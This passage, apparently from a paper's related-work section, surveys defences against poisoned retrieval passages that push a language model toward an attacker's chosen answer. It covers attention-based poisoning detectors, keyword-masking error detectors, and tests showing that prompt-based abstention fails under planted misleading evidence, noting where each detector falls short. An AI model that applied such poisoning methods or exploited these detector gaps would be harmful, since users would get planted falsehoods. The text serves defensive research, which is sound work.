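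When the documents were poisoned, the model's answers also had a higher average token probability and varied less between samples, so MaxProb or a measure of agreement would tend to score answers produced under attack as more likely to be correct. The concentrated attention could cause the same error with HeadEntropy.

D-SCAN predicts whether the documents are poisoned, not whether the answer is wrong, so it is not a calibrator. It also detected attacks that failed to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. This is useful for security, but a system that withheld every flagged answer would withhold some correct ones. Ren and colleagues used the same kind of attack for training and testing, and all their questions required several documents. On a simpler question with one relevant document, attention might concentrate on that document even without an attack.

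*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) explains that words related to the attacker's chosen answer attract unusually high attention, and describes a filter that discards passages with abnormal attention scores. The filter protects the model's input but does not assess its answers.

The recent method most similar to LimeCal is the keyword detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. It measures how hiding a word changes the model's preference between its chosen answer and an alternative, then trains a classifier on the results. In one example, the correct answer was a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton had been associated with the All-Stars.

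The detector hides each keyword in turn to find an influential one, removes it, and repeats the test on the remaining words. It uses a second round because the influence of a single keyword was about as large for right answers as for wrong ones. If the removed word had led the model to a wrong answer, the model may now favor the correct one, whereas removing a word that supported a correct answer usually leaves the model uncertain.

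With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUROC was 0.949 on TriviaQA and 0.919 on DROP, compared with 0.840 and 0.869 for SAPLMA. After training only on questions about scientists, it scored 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Both sets of questions had the same structure, so this result shows transfer only to new subjects, not to new kinds of question. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, another hidden-state detector scored higher, at 0.806 compared with 0.747.

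These results show that measuring the effect of hiding words can still help predict errors in a language model newer than Ye and Durrett's. But the distractions were true associations that competed with other information, not false statements planted in a passage. If the misleading words come from a planted statement, the model may have no correct preference for the detector to recover by hiding them.

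In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested planted statements, but with prompts instead of attention or attributions. He replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages without the answer. He told three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers they gave when the evidence was misleading, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

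Setiawan also had each model abstain when its answer conflicted with its closed-book answer and it was confident in the closed-book one. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers to ordinary questions. A less strict check used an entailment model to compare the closed-book answer with the passages. It kept more of the correct answers but failed when the closed-book answer was wrong and the misleading passage supported it.
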